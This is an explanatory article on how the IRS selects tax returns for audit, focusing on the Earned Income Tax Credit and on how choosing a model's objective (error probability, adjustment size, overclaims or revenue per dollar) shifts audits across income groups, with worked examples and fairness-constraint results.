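# Choosing what a tax audit model should look for, and whom each choice selects

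## How tax returns are selected for audit

A tax audit checks whether the person or business that filed a tax return reported the right amount of tax. Tax authorities accept most returns as filed, because checking every one would take far more staff than they have. Many now use statistical models to help choose which returns to audit. The model gives each return a score, and examiners work on the returns that score highest.

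Someone has to decide what the score should measure, such as the chance that a return contains an error, the size of the error, the amount of a tax credit wrongly claimed, or the revenue an audit would bring in for each dollar it costs. The quantity a model uses to rank returns is its objective, and different objectives select different people. Most of what researchers know about this comes from studying the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency. The IRS does not collect information on race, yet Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC).

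### What an audit involves

Most IRS audits are correspondence audits, which are done by mail. The IRS writes to the taxpayer about one or a few items on the return and sets a deadline for sending supporting documents. In a typical field audit, an examiner meets the taxpayer at home or at a place of business, goes through the records and covers more of the return, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* (2023). Mail audits cost the agency much less than in-person audits. Correspondence audits made up 81% of all audits the IRS closed in fiscal year 2025, and 99% of those opened because of an EITC claim, according to its *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*.

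An audit ends either with no change or with an adjustment, which is a change to the tax or refund on the return. A taxpayer who owes more after an adjustment must pay the difference and sometimes a penalty, and can dispute the result before the IRS's appeals office or in federal court. If the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the item in question, which is called a default closure.

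Whether an audit comes before or after the refund also matters. In a pre-refund audit, the IRS holds the disputed money until the case is over. In a post-refund audit, the taxpayer has already received the money and may have to pay it back. Pre-refund audits appeal to the agency because it has no money to recover, but they delay payment even to taxpayers whose claims turn out to be right. Elzayn and colleagues report that for 2014, about two-thirds of audits of EITC claimants came before the refund, and 94% were conducted by mail.

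Audits by mail are cheap for the IRS but can be hard for taxpayers. Lower-income households may have trouble understanding the notice, getting the right documents or finding expert help. The Congressional Research Service also notes that people whose EITC claims the IRS has audited appear less likely to claim the credit in later years, even when the audit found nothing wrong.

### The Earned Income Tax Credit

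The EITC supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. It is a refundable credit, so if it is larger than the tax a worker owes, the government pays the worker the difference. About 31 million households receive it, at a cost of $64 billion a year, and it has replaced welfare as the country's largest cash safety net program.

The credit depends on family size and income. It rises with earnings, levels off, then falls to zero. For a single parent of three in 2014, it grew by 45 cents for each dollar earned up to $13,650, where it reached its maximum of $6,143. It stayed there until income passed $17,830, then shrank by about 21 cents per additional dollar and ran out at $46,997. Workers without children could get at most $496. For the parent earning $13,650, the credit was worth more than five months' earnings, and a pre-refund audit can delay a sum that large.

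Most of the money depends on children, and a child must pass several tests. The relationship test requires the child to be the claimant's son or daughter, stepchild, grandchild, sibling, niece or nephew, or to have another relationship listed in the law. The residency test requires the child to have lived with the claimant for more than half the year. The child must also generally be under 19, or under 24 if a full-time student. If two adults qualify to claim the same child, tie-breaker rules decide which of them can.

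By official estimates, about a quarter of Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) dollars are improper payments, which include honest mistakes as well as fraud. Many observers blame the complexity of the credit's rules. The share of claims with some mistake has been higher. The Congressional Research Service cites an IRS estimate of 42% to 49% for 2006 to 2008.

Underreporting is the gap between the tax a person correctly owes and the tax that person reported, whatever the source. It includes overclaims, which are credits the person was not entitled to. If a grandmother claims the credit for a child who spent most of the year with the mother, all of her underreporting is an overclaim. If a self-employed roofer leaves out half of the year's receipts and so looks poor enough for the credit, part of the underreporting is an overclaim and the rest is ordinary tax on the hidden income.

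### How the IRS scores returns

The IRS handles many of the most obvious errors without an audit. It corrects bad arithmetic automatically, compares returns with the wage reports that employers send in, and screens for identity theft. When two people claim the same child, it sometimes writes to them and lets them sort it out. The scoring systems used for audit selection therefore deal largely with the remaining returns, on which something looks doubtful but nothing is proven.

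The older system for selecting returns in general is the discriminant score, or DIF score. It comes from a discriminant function, a statistical formula that weighs several characteristics of a return to classify it as probably needing a change or probably not. Sam Brotman's *IRS Audit Statistics 2026*, a tax lawyer's guide for clients, describes the score as flagging statistical outliers. The score applies to the return as a whole, and a high score does not determine which issues the audit will cover. According to Elzayn and colleagues, in programs that rank returns by total noncompliance, IRS examiners then read the selected returns and pick the issues that look most promising.

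The IRS uses a separate system, the Dependent Database (DDb), to select returns that claim refundable credits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes the system in *Tax Enforcement* (2024). As returns come in, the DDb matches them against a federal registry of child support orders and custody, and against Kidlink, a Social Security Administration file that links parents' Social Security numbers to those of their newborn children. Rules then flag returns that look inconsistent, such as, hypothetically, one in which a father claims a child whom the registry places with the mother. A risk model scores the flagged returns. The program drops any that the IRS has already picked for other reasons and selects from the rest by rank. No examiner reviews the selection before the audit starts.

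In fiscal year 2022, the DDb selected 264,577 of the 326,850 audits in the IRS division that handles refundable credits. A separate program that checks returns for overstated income and withholding selected most of the rest.

The IRS does not publish its formulas or the particular features of a return that raise its risk of audit, since people who knew them could adjust their returns to avoid one. It has confirmed some of the inputs, including the custody and birth records, and has confirmed that race and where the taxpayer lives are not used. Elzayn and colleagues, whose team included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, saw more of the details than outsiders do but could not publish them, so they built simulated selection models to show what a change of objective would do.

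### Why random audits matter

The audits described so far are operational audits, ordinary enforcement audits of returns that looked risky. The IRS also runs random research audits under its National Research Program (NRP). Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whether or not anything looks odd. The agency stratifies the sample by dividing taxpayers into groups and drawing at random from each, at rates that differ between groups. Analysts then weight each audited return by the number of returns it represents.

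The IRS audits some returns at random because an audit reveals errors only on the return under audit. Suppose the IRS spent a decade auditing claims for nephews and never audited a house painter. Its files would hold thousands of proven errors in nephew claims and none in painters' returns. A model trained on those files would give painters low scores however much income they hid, and the new audits would add more nephew claims to the files. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. More operational audits would not fix it, because they are selected in the same biased way. In a random sample, a return's chance of being picked does not depend on how suspicious it looks within its group, so the errors found can represent those in the population, including errors on kinds of return that the IRS normally leaves alone. Researchers can therefore also use the sample to study whom a quite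 different selection rule would have caught.

Research audits are expensive, so the IRS does few of them. They made up only about 2% of audits for tax year 2014. The IRS carried out roughly 13,500 to 15,500 a year between 2010 and 2014, and Elzayn and colleagues pooled all five years to get 71,878. Even in a line-by-line audit, an examiner can miss cash income that left no record.

### How many returns, and whose

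Elzayn and colleagues work mainly with returns for income earned in 2014, the latest year for which nearly all audits were complete when they did their analysis. Americans filed about 148 million individual returns for that year, and the IRS made 780,627 operational audits of them, or 0.53%. It audited 1.45% of the returns that claimed the EITC and 0.31% of those that did not. About 19% of taxpayers claimed the credit, and their returns received roughly half of the audits.

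Audit rates have dropped since 2015. The table compares IRS figures for that year with those for 2021, the latest year with reasonably complete data. The IRS normally has three years to act on a return, so audits of later years are still under way. Total positive income is the sum of a taxpayer's income from every source that made money, ignoring losses.

| Total positive income | Audited, tax year 2015 | Audited, tax year 2021 |
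|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| $1 to $25,000 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| $25,000 to $500,000 | 0.4% to 0.6% | 0.2% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| $10 million or more | 9.5% | 6.6% |
| All individual returns | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Returns selected over an EITC claim | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The top row of the table covers people with no positive income. The Tax Policy Center's *Who Gets Audited By The IRS?* points out that some of them own businesses that lost money, so they are not necessarily poor, and their audit rate is less strange than it looks. From there the rate falls, stays flat across the broad middle and climbs steeply above $1 million. The IRS therefore does not audit the poor more than the very rich, but a worker who claims the EITC is about as likely to be audited as someone with an income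 between $500,000 and $1 million.

The gap in audit rates between EITC claimants and other people on modest incomes is wider than the usual comparison suggests. The Tax Policy Center compares the 0.7% audit rate for EITC returns with 0.3% for everyone with an income from $1 to $75,000, but the 0.3% includes EITC audits. If nearly all EITC returns fall in that range, the rate for the rest is a little under 0.2%. These figures mostly reflect the IRS before 2025, when it shed thousands of auditors and other staff, according to the CBS News article *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

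### The bargain of 1997

The heavy auditing of EITC returns began as a political deal in 1997. Elzayn and colleagues, drawing on press coverage, report that House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve funding for the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement of its rules. On May 8 of that year, the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, held a hearing on an IRS study of errors in EITC claims. It later published the record as *Internal Revenue Service's 1995 Earned Income Tax Credit Compliance Study* (1998).

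By 1999 the IRS was auditing poor people at a higher rate than wealthy ones, a finding that was the lead story in the New York Times on April 12, 2000. The figures came from TRAC, a Syracuse University research group that collects data on federal agencies. TRAC's *Special Advisory* of that month attributed the shift partly to Congress's demand for action on the earned income tax credit (EITC) and partly to the shrinking of the IRS, which had 31% fewer full-time employees at the end of 1999 than in 1988. Large and complicated returns need face-to-face audits, and the rate of those in 1999 was one-fifth of the 1981 rate. Congress's demand explains why there were so many EITC audits, but the reversal between rich and poor also required the steep decline in face-to-face audits.

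Higher-income taxpayers are again audited at higher rates, but the IRS still emphasizes EITC audits. One reason is money. IRS officials told GAO, for a 2022 report, that audits of higher-income people are more complex and need staff to review them, while lower-income audits are more automated and can continue with fewer staff. Another reason is the credit's error rate. Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments and plan to reduce them, and the IRS has made EITC audits part of its plan. The law in effect requires some research audits of EITC returns, but, as Elzayn and colleagues point out, it sets no quota for operational audits, so the IRS could do fewer of them.

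### A prediction and a policy decision

The IRS chooses not only how many EITC returns to audit but also what to look for on them. The choice of what to look for is easy to overlook because identifying incorrect returns seems like a purely factual matter. Elzayn and colleagues separate selecting returns into a prediction task and a policy decision. The prediction task is to identify taxpayers who have underreported in a way that an audit would uncover. The policy decision is which type of underreporting to predict and pursue.

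The IRS makes decisions of this sort routinely. Before the DDb selects anyone, staff in the refundable credits division use a planning tool to settle how many audits of each type to carry out each month. GAO lists four quantities that they can tell the tool to make as large or as small as possible:

- the dollars that audits protect or bring in
- the no-change rate, or share of audits that yield no additional revenue
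- the time an audit takes
- the share of taxpayers who reply

IRS officials said that in recent years they have planned audits around the dollar amounts at stake. But the IRS judges the DDb mainly by its no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the return, which doesn't reflect the size of the errors found.

Even if a tax agency knew the true error on every return, it would still have to decide which errors to look for. Suppose two returns both claim the EITC. A warehouse worker has claimed a nephew who lived elsewhere for most of the year, and the credit is $3,000 too high. A contractor has hidden enough income to be $6,000 short, of which $1,500 is credit and the rest is tax. The agency would select the warehouse worker first if it were looking for wrongly claimed credits, but the contractor first if it were looking for unpaid tax of every kind.

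## Four objectives for an audit model, written out and compared

Setting a selection model's objective means turning a broad goal into something a computer can calculate for each return. Official goals rarely come in that form. In 1976 the IRS had three goals for its Audit Division, according to a 1979 report by the National Bureau of Standards: a high degree of voluntary compliance, equity, and the greatest net direct yield from audits. In the IRS's 2007 manual, the primary objective in choosing returns was "to promote the highest degree of voluntary compliance". An examiner can measure only one of these goals, yield, from a finished audit. Voluntary compliance can't be measured that way because it depends on what people report when nobody audits them.

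Four narrower objectives can each be written as a formula: the lowest no-change rate, the largest adjustments, the largest overclaims of refundable credits, and the most revenue for each dollar spent on audits.

### The four scores

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, put audit selection into symbols, and most of the notation here is theirs. For each return i:

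- δᵢ is the adjustment, the tax correctly owed minus the tax reported. It is negative if the taxpayer reported too much.
- oᵢ is the part of δᵢ that comes from overclaimed refundable credits.
- cᵢ is what the audit costs the agency.
- aᵢ is 1 if the agency audits the return and 0 if it does not.

The agency has to predict δᵢ and oᵢ before the audit, so in the table Pr is a predicted probability and E is a predicted average.

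| Objective | Score for return i |
|---|---|
| Lowest no-change rate | Pr(δᵢ > τ) |
| Largest adjustments | E(δᵢ) |
| Largest overclaims of refundable credits | E(oᵢ) |
| Most revenue per dollar of audit cost | E(δᵢ) / cᵢ |

The agency treats any error at or below a threshold, τ (tau), as too small to matter. Black and colleagues set τ at $200. The no-change rate is the number of audits with an adjustment no larger than τ, divided by the number of all audits, Σaᵢ. If the agency does exactly n audits, the denominator is always n, so it gets the lowest expected rate by auditing the n returns most likely to have an error above τ. A model that predicts this probability is a classification model. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the IRS's DIF score as working in roughly this way, and the IRS referred in a memo to "statistics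 indicating the probability of substantial error".

An agency that wants to find the largest adjustments needs a regression model, which predicts a dollar amount. Henderson and colleagues adopt this objective for their selection program, which chooses a batch of returns each year and tries to maximize the total adjustment. Both the size and the direction of an error now matter. Suppose a return is equally likely to understate or overstate the tax owed by $1,000. It has a 50% chance of an adjustment above $200 in the government's favor, but its expected adjustment is zero.

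The score for overclaims counts only the unpaid tax that comes from wrongly claimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues include three credits: the EITC, the Additional Child Tax Credit for parents, and the American Opportunity Tax Credit for college costs. They point out that an overclaim cannot exceed the maximum credit, whereas the amount of income a person can leave out has no limit. A business owner who hides $200,000 may therefore score no higher than one who hides $20,000.

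Revenue per dollar is the expected adjustment divided by the cost of the audit. Some analysts divide net revenue, which is the adjustment minus the cost, by the cost instead. This lowers every ratio by 1, so the ranking doesn't change.

### Four kinds of return

A hypothetical example shows how far apart these scores can be. An agency has 4,000 doubtful returns, 1,000 of each of the following types.

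| Type | What looks doubtful | Chance of error | Error if wrong | Part that is credit | Cost of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A child claimed for the EITC | 90% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $25 |
| B | The income of a sole trader who claims the EITC | 80% | $15,000 | $3,000 | $400 |
| C | A wealthy investor's gains | 50% | $60,000 | none | $5,000 |
| D | A small deduction without documents | 97% | $300 | none | $25 |

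The costs for A and B are close to real ones. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that the IRS spent an average of $23.09 auditing an EITC return without substantial business income and $369.70 auditing one with it. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every error within a type is the same size and that the agency can't tell in advance which returns of that type are wrong.

### With a fixed number of audits

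Suppose first that the agency can do 1,000 audits, whatever they cost. It takes the 1,000 returns with the highest scores, which in this example always means all the returns of one type. These are the results it can expect:

| Type audited | No-change rate | Adjustments | Credit overclaims | Cost | Adjustments per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $25,000 | $180 |
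| B | 20% | $12 million | $2.4 million | $400,000 | $30 |
| C | 50% | $30 million | none | $5 million | $6 |
| D | 3% | $291,000 | none | $25,000 | $11.64 |

To get the lowest no-change rate, an agency audits D. It finds an error in 970 of its 1,000 audits and collects $291,000. The expected revenue from ten audits of investors is slightly higher. Errors in D are nearly certain because few people keep receipts for small deductions, and the score counts all errors above $200 equally.

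If the agency looks for credit overclaims, it audits A. The average sole trader in B owes more than two and a half times as much as the average claimant in A, but four-fifths of what the trader owes is ordinary tax, which doesn't count toward the score.

If the model looks for the largest adjustments, it selects the 1,000 investors in C. Half of them go through an expensive audit that finds nothing, and the other 500 owe $30 million between them. After the $5 million cost of the audits, that leaves $25 million, by far the best result for revenue. But the agency would have to find that $5 million, which is 200 times what it would spend on A or D.

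In practice, different parts of a tax agency deal with different returns. A division responsible for the EITC would see only A and B. If it wanted to find the most unpaid tax with a fixed number of audits, it would audit the sole traders in B. It would audit the parents and other relatives in A if it wanted to find overclaims, get the lowest no-change rate or raise the most revenue per dollar. An outsider who noticed that the division audited mostly A could rule out total unpaid tax as its objective, but couldn't tell which of the other three it was following.

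The contrast depends on the numbers. If the sole traders had overclaimed $6,000 in credits instead of $3,000, their expected overclaim would be $4,800, slightly more than the $4,500 for A. An agency looking for overclaimed credits would then choose B as well.

### Moving the threshold

The first of these results also depends on the $200 threshold. If the agency raises the threshold to $500, an error of $300 no longer counts. The chance that a D return has a large enough error drops from 97% to zero, and the no-change rate for the same 1,000 audits rises from 3% to 100%. The agency would audit A instead, since A returns have a 90% chance of an error above $500, the highest of any type. As the threshold rises, the agency selects each of the four types in turn.

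| Threshold | Type audited | Audits that find an error above the threshold | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to $299 | D | 97% | $291,000 |
| $300 to $4,999 | A | 90% | $4.5 million |
| $5,000 to $14,999 | B | 80% | $12 million |
| $15,000 to $59,999 | C | 50% | $30 million |

Here, a higher threshold gives the agency more revenue but also more audits that find nothing. With real returns, the changes would be more gradual because errors of the same kind vary in size. In simulations on real data, Black and colleagues raised the threshold for one classification model from $200 to $10,000. Revenue rose from about $3 billion to $10 billion, and the no-change rate rose from 3.5% to 64.1%.

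With a high enough threshold, the classification model in the example chooses the same returns as the regression model. The two scores have a simple mathematical connection. For a return on which the error can't be negative:

E(δᵢ) = ∫₀^∞ Pr(δᵢ > τ) dτ

The expected adjustment is the area under a curve that shows, for each possible threshold, the chance that the error exceeds it. For B, the chance is 80% at every threshold up to $15,000 and zero after that, so the expected adjustment is 0.8 × $15,000 = $12,000. A classification model uses the height of this curve at a single threshold, and choosing that threshold is another policy decision.

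### With a fixed budget

A limit on the number of audits is convenient for researchers, but an agency usually has a limited budget. The constraint then changes from Σaᵢ = n to Σaᵢcᵢ ≤ K, where K is the budget in dollars. In most of Black and colleagues' simulations, the agency audits 0.644% of taxpayers, and in the rest it has $125 million to spend.

Choosing audits under a budget is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a person packs the most valuable contents into a bag with a weight limit. In the fractional version, the person can also take part of an item. Ruzzo (2004), in computer science lecture slides, gives the example of a bag that holds a weight of 5 and three boxes of chocolates, one weighing 3 and worth $24, one weighing 2 and worth $18, and one weighing 1 and worth $12. Packing the most valuable boxes first fills the bag with $42 worth of chocolates. Starting with the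 box worth the most per unit of weight, which is the smallest, then adding the next best and two-thirds of the largest, raises the total to $46.

The general rule is to take items in order of value divided by weight until the bag is full. *A Group-Based Resource Allocation Model for the Fractional Knapsack Problem* (2026) includes a proof that this always gives the best result, and calls the method the Dantzig greedy strategy. For audits, the value is the expected adjustment and the weight is the cost, so the agency should rank returns by E(δᵢ)/cᵢ.

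The best plan follows the ranking because any plan that pays for a return with a lower ratio while leaving out one with a higher ratio can be improved by moving money from the first to the second. Suppose an agency spends $400 on a sole trader in B while at least 16 returns in A remain unaudited. If it moved the $400 to A, it would lose an expected $12,000 and gain 16 × $4,500, or $72,000.

Suppose the example agency has $400,000. Type A has the highest ratio, at $180 per dollar, so the agency audits all 1,000 of those returns for $25,000. B comes next, at $30 per dollar, and the remaining $375,000 pays for 937 of them. The expected total is about $15.7 million. If the agency had kept ranking by the size of the adjustment, it would have started with C, the investors, whose audits each cost as much as 200 audits of A. The money would have run out after 80 audits, with an expected total of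 $2.4 million.

| Ranking | What $400,000 pays for | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per dollar | 1,000 of A, 937 of B | $15.7 million |
| Expected overclaim | 1,000 of A, 937 of B | $15.7 million |
| Chance of an error above $200 | 1,000 of D, 1,000 of A, 875 of B | $15.3 million |
| Expected adjustment | 80 of C | $2.4 million |

When the number of audits was fixed, ranking by the chance of an error raised the least revenue for the agency, and ranking by the expected adjustment raised the most. When the budget was fixed instead, the same expected-adjustment ranking raised the least. Ranking by the chance of an error came close to the best result, because the returns most likely to be wrong also happened to be the cheapest to audit. Black and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they gave their simulated agency a tight budget.

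After the 937th audit of B, $200 is left, half the price of another one. In the fractional solution, that pays for half an audit and brings the total to $15.75 million. An agency can't do half an audit, but the difference is tiny when it does thousands. In the research data, each return represents many taxpayers, so auditing a fraction of them makes sense.

### What the size of the budget changes

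The ranking by revenue per dollar is the same at any budget, but the mix of people audited changes. With $25,000, the agency audits only A. A budget of $425,000 also covers all of B, and $450,000 covers all of D as well. The wealthy investors come last, so an agency with $450,000 or less audits none of them. Every type brings in more than it costs to audit, so an agency interested only in net revenue would want $5.45 million, enough to audit all 1,000 investors too.

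"Revenue per dollar" can also mean either the highest total revenue for a given budget, which the knapsack rule gives, or the highest ratio of revenue to spending. An agency that maximized the ratio would stop after A, report $180 collected for each dollar spent, and leave $375,000 of its budget unused. Spending the rest on B lowers the average to about $39 but brings in another $11.2 million. The no-change rate has the same weakness, since an agency without a required number of audits could achieve 3% by auditing only D.

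The example also assumes that the last return of each type is as good as the first. GAO made a similar assumption when it analyzed IRS audits opened in 2007 and 2008. It estimated that moving about $124 million from less productive groups of returns to more productive ones could have added $1 billion a year to the $5.5 billion the IRS was collecting, if each group's average revenue per dollar stayed the same. That may not hold if examiners have already picked the most promising returns in a group, because additional audits could then bring in well below the average.

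An agency can also run short of examiners with a particular expertise before it runs out of money, as Black and colleagues note. Someone who checks school records by mail can't necessarily examine an investment partnership. If the agency has a fixed number of each kind of examiner, it can't replace one audit of C with 200 of A, at least in the short run, so it would do better to rank returns separately for each group of staff.

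An agency with a limited budget may also have to reach a minimum number of people. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) addresses this problem, using an employment agency that can't afford to train every unemployed person but has a coverage requirement to meet. A tax agency might set a minimum for one group, such as 50 audits of wealthy investors. In our tax example, those would take $250,000 of the $400,000 budget. The agency could still audit all of A, but only 312 of B, and its expected revenue would fall from $15.7 million to $9.7 million. That is a loss of $6 million, or $120,000 for each investor audited. The agency might consider this worthwhile to show wealthy people that they are not exempt.

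### Costs to taxpayers and effects on other people

None of the four scores includes the burden an audit places on the taxpayer. In A, 100 of the 1,000 claimants did nothing wrong. The agency spends $2,500 auditing them, and some may wait months for a refund they need for rent.

*Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions* (Caspi, Goldin and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule that takes these costs into account. The benefit of auditing more people in a group is the revenue from those audits, plus the extra tax others report for fear of an audit, minus the agency's costs. The agency then subtracts what the audited people lose, in payments and in the trouble of the audit, weighted by how much a dollar matters to them. If a dollar is worth as much to the taxpayer as to the government, the tax collected cancels out, and only the effect on other people's reporting can justify the costs. If a dollar matters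 less to a wealthy investor than to a parent claiming the EITC, collecting $5,000 from the investor does more good than collecting it from the parent.

In the model, a predicted average is enough for revenue and costs, however uncertain the prediction, but it may not be enough for the weights. An unexpectedly large adjustment suggests that the person was richer than the return indicated and will miss the money less. If two taxpayers have the same expected adjustment and look equally needy, the one with the less certain outcome can therefore be the better choice for an audit.

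## Predicting the chance of an error or its size: effects by income

In the invented example with four types of return, ranking returns by the chance of an error led the agency to audit small deductions, while ranking them by the size of the error led it to audit wealthy investors. Black and colleagues ran the same comparison on real returns and looked at the incomes of the people each ranking selected. With the number of audits fixed, switching from the chance of an error to its size moved audits from low- and middle-income taxpayers to high-income ones and raised at least two and a half times as much money.

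### The experiment

Black and colleagues used 71,900 random research audits from 2010 to 2014 and converted all amounts to 2014 dollars. They sorted taxpayers into ten equal groups by the total positive income on their returns, since the IRS doesn't know anyone's true income when it decides whom to audit. The top tenth starts at about $126,000.

In this sample, the share of people who understated their tax by more than $200 rises with income, and the average error is largest in the top tenth. But in its ordinary audits in 2014, among people with incomes up to $1 million, the IRS audited those at the very bottom at a higher rate than everyone except those near the top of that range. Audits of EITC claimants accounted for much of the high rate at the bottom. Leaving out audits of eligibility for the credit lowers the peak there from about 1.2% to 0.7%. Leaving out all EITC claimants with less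 than $25,000 of self-employment income almost eliminates it.

One possible explanation was that the IRS relied on a crude model, so the researchers trained several kinds of model to test this. Linear discriminant analysis, which resembles the formula behind the IRS's DIF score, gives each characteristic of a return a fixed weight. A random forest averages the results of many decision trees, which sort returns by a series of yes-or-no questions. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The tree-based models are more flexible because they can detect combinations of characteristics, such as a deduction that is suspicious only at certain incomes.

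The researchers trained each model on 75% of the sample and tested it on the other 25%. They trained the tree-based models both as classifiers and as regressions, and used a $200 threshold for all the classifiers. They then ranked the test returns by score and selected the top 0.644%, which matches the average audit rate from 2010 to 2014 and equals about 1,125,000 audits a year nationwide. As a benchmark, they also ranked the returns by their true errors, as would an oracle, an imaginary selector that knows the error on every return.

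### What each model selected

The average in the table is the total divided by 1,125,000 audits. The last column gives the share of audits that the oracle would also have chosen.

| Model | Prediction | No-change rate | Adjustments | Average per audit | Shared with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | Chance of an error | 12.8% | $6.07 billion | $5,400 | 9% |
| Random forest | Chance of an error | 3.5% | $3.05 billion | $2,700 | 0% |
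| Gradient boosting | Chance of an error | 4.2% | $4.05 billion | $3,600 | 0% |
| Random forest | Size of the error | 23.3% | $10.22 billion | $9,100 | 23% |
| Gradient boosting | Size of the error | 20.0% | $10.20 billion | $9,100 | 22% |
| Oracle | None needed | 0% | $29.40 billion | $26,100 | 100% |

Only about 39,000 of the random forest classifier's 1,125,000 audits would have ended without a substantial error, compared with 144,000 for the linear discriminant. But the random forest would have raised half as much money. Almost everyone it selected had a lower-middle or middle income, and nobody was in the top fifth. The gradient boosting classifier concentrated on the fourth to eighth tenths of the income distribution. The linear discriminant's audit rate rose roughly with income, and steeply near the top.

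A crude model doesn't seem to explain why the IRS audited so many people with low incomes. The simplest classifier selected the most high earners, and better classifiers made the mismatch worse. Black and colleagues suggest that the peak at low incomes came from other policy and modeling choices.

Under both regression models, audit rates rose almost steadily with income, close to the oracle's pattern. The errors that the random forest regression found averaged roughly $11,800, compared with $2,800 for the classifier. The regression also put many more people through audits that found no error, about 262,000 a year.

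### Why the better classifier chose lower incomes

Black and colleagues point to the difficulty of telling which high-income returns contain errors, even though errors are more common and larger at high incomes. A classifier ranks highest the returns that almost certainly contain an error, and it treats all errors above $200 the same.

For example, a hypothetical agency can audit 1,000 of the 20,000 returns it receives, half of which report modest incomes and half high incomes. A tenth of the modest-income returns share a combination of entries that suggests an error.

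| Returns | Number | Chance of an error | Error if wrong | Expected adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest income, telltale combination | 1,000 | 97% | $2,800 | $2,716 |
| Modest income, all others | 9,000 | 30% | $2,800 | $840 |
| High income | 10,000 | 55% | $20,000 | $11,000 |

A flexible classifier detects the combination and selects those 1,000 returns. The agency finds 970 errors worth $2.7 million and audits nobody with a high income, although high-income returns are wrong more often as a group. A cruder classifier that misses the combination relies on the overall error rates, about 37% for modest returns and 55% for high-income returns, so it selects 1,000 high-income returns. The agency then finds 550 errors worth $11 million. A regression model makes the same selection as the cruder classifier because it takes the $20,000 into account.

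This would explain why the flexible classifiers tend to select lower-income taxpayers while the linear discriminant tends to select higher-income ones, though the researchers didn't test the explanation separately. If it is right, better information about wealthy people would help a classifier too. The researchers give the example of requiring foreign banks to report on the accounts they hold.

Raising the error threshold also makes a classifier more sensitive to the size of errors, but the income mix did not shift steadily in one direction as the threshold rose. The random forest selected much the same incomes at $1,000 as at $200. At $5,000, it concentrated even more on lower incomes, and at $10,000 it switched almost entirely to high incomes. The EITC may be part of the reason, because its maximum credit was $6,143. A disallowed claim could therefore exceed a $5,000 threshold but not,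 on its own, a $10,000 one.

With the $10,000 threshold, the classifier raised about as much revenue as regression. Its no-change rate was much higher, but the two rates may not be comparable, because the researchers counted errors of up to $10,000 as no change for the classifier.

### Vertical equity as a condition on audit rates

Most formal definitions of fairness in machine learning concern horizontal equity, which means treating similar people alike. Vertical equity means treating people appropriately differently when they differ in a relevant way. In taxation, that difference is usually income, and people disagree about what treatment is appropriate.

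Black and colleagues turn the idea into a condition they can check, called monotonicity. If b and b′ are two of the ten income groups, and aᵢ is 1 for an audited return as before, the condition is:

If b ≥ b′, then Pr(aᵢ = 1 | group b) ≥ Pr(aᵢ = 1 | group b′)

Under this condition, the audit rate never falls as income rises. They give two reasons for choosing it. First, errors rise with income, so an agency that knew the true errors would audit high earners more. Second, a dollar or a lost day generally matters more to a person with less money, so policymakers may want to avoid concentrating audits on the poor.

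The condition uses reported income, which can be misleading. The oracle would audit about 2% of people who report an income in the top tenth, but also up to 1% of people who report no income or a middling one. When Black and colleagues sorted taxpayers by the income auditors established, the oracle's audits fell almost entirely in the top third, and its rate for the highest group rose to about 4.5%. Some of the people it picked near the bottom of reported income were therefore well-off and had hidden income. A rule that keeps audit rates low for low reported incomes protects these people as well as the poor.

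### Adding fairness constraints to the classifier

An agency could keep its classifier and add a rule for distributing audits. Black and colleagues tried four such rules on the random forest classifier, three of them standard in the fairness literature.

| Constraint | Requirement | No-change rate | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.5% | $3.05 billion |
| Equal audit rates | The same audit rate in every income group | 8.0% | $2.75 billion |
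| Equal true positive rates | The same audit rate in every group for people with an error | 12.4% | $0.69 billion |
| Equalized odds | The same audit rate in every group for people with an error, and likewise for people without one | 13.6% | $0.53 billion |
| Monotonicity | An audit rate that never falls as income rises | 4.0% | $3.00 billion |

There was some reason to expect equalized odds to work. Suppose an agency audits a share t of the people with errors and a share f of the people without them, and both shares are the same in every income group. A group of n people, m of whom have errors, then gets this many audits:

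A = tm + f(n − m) = fn + (t − f)m

If the agency is more likely to audit a person with an error than one without (t > f), groups with more errors get more audits. Error rates rise with income, so audit rates should rise too. With equal true positive rates, a group's audit rate is tm/p, where p is the share of its audits that find an error. Groups with more errors then get more audits unless p rises at least as fast as m.

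These constraints did not hold for the people the agency would have audited. The researchers used a training method that builds the constraint into the model, and it worked on the training data. The model trained for equal audit rates flagged between 35% and 37% of returns in every income group. But an agency that audits 0.644% of returns would reach fewer than one in fifty of the flagged returns. The constraint equalizes the share of returns the model flags in each group but does not control which returns rank highest. When the researchers took only the highest-ranked test returns, the model selected almost nobody with an income above $47,000.

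They also tried adjusting each group's cutoff after training to equalize either audit rates or true positive rates. Neither adjustment changed the pattern of audits by income, because a new cutoff changes the result for borderline returns, while the agency audits the returns furthest above it.

Training for equal true positive rates or equalized odds shifted some audits to higher incomes, though fewer than the oracle would have placed there. The average audit brought in about $600 or $470, respectively, compared with $2,700 without a constraint. The training probably disrupted the order at the top of the ranking, where the unconstrained model had placed the returns most likely to contain errors.

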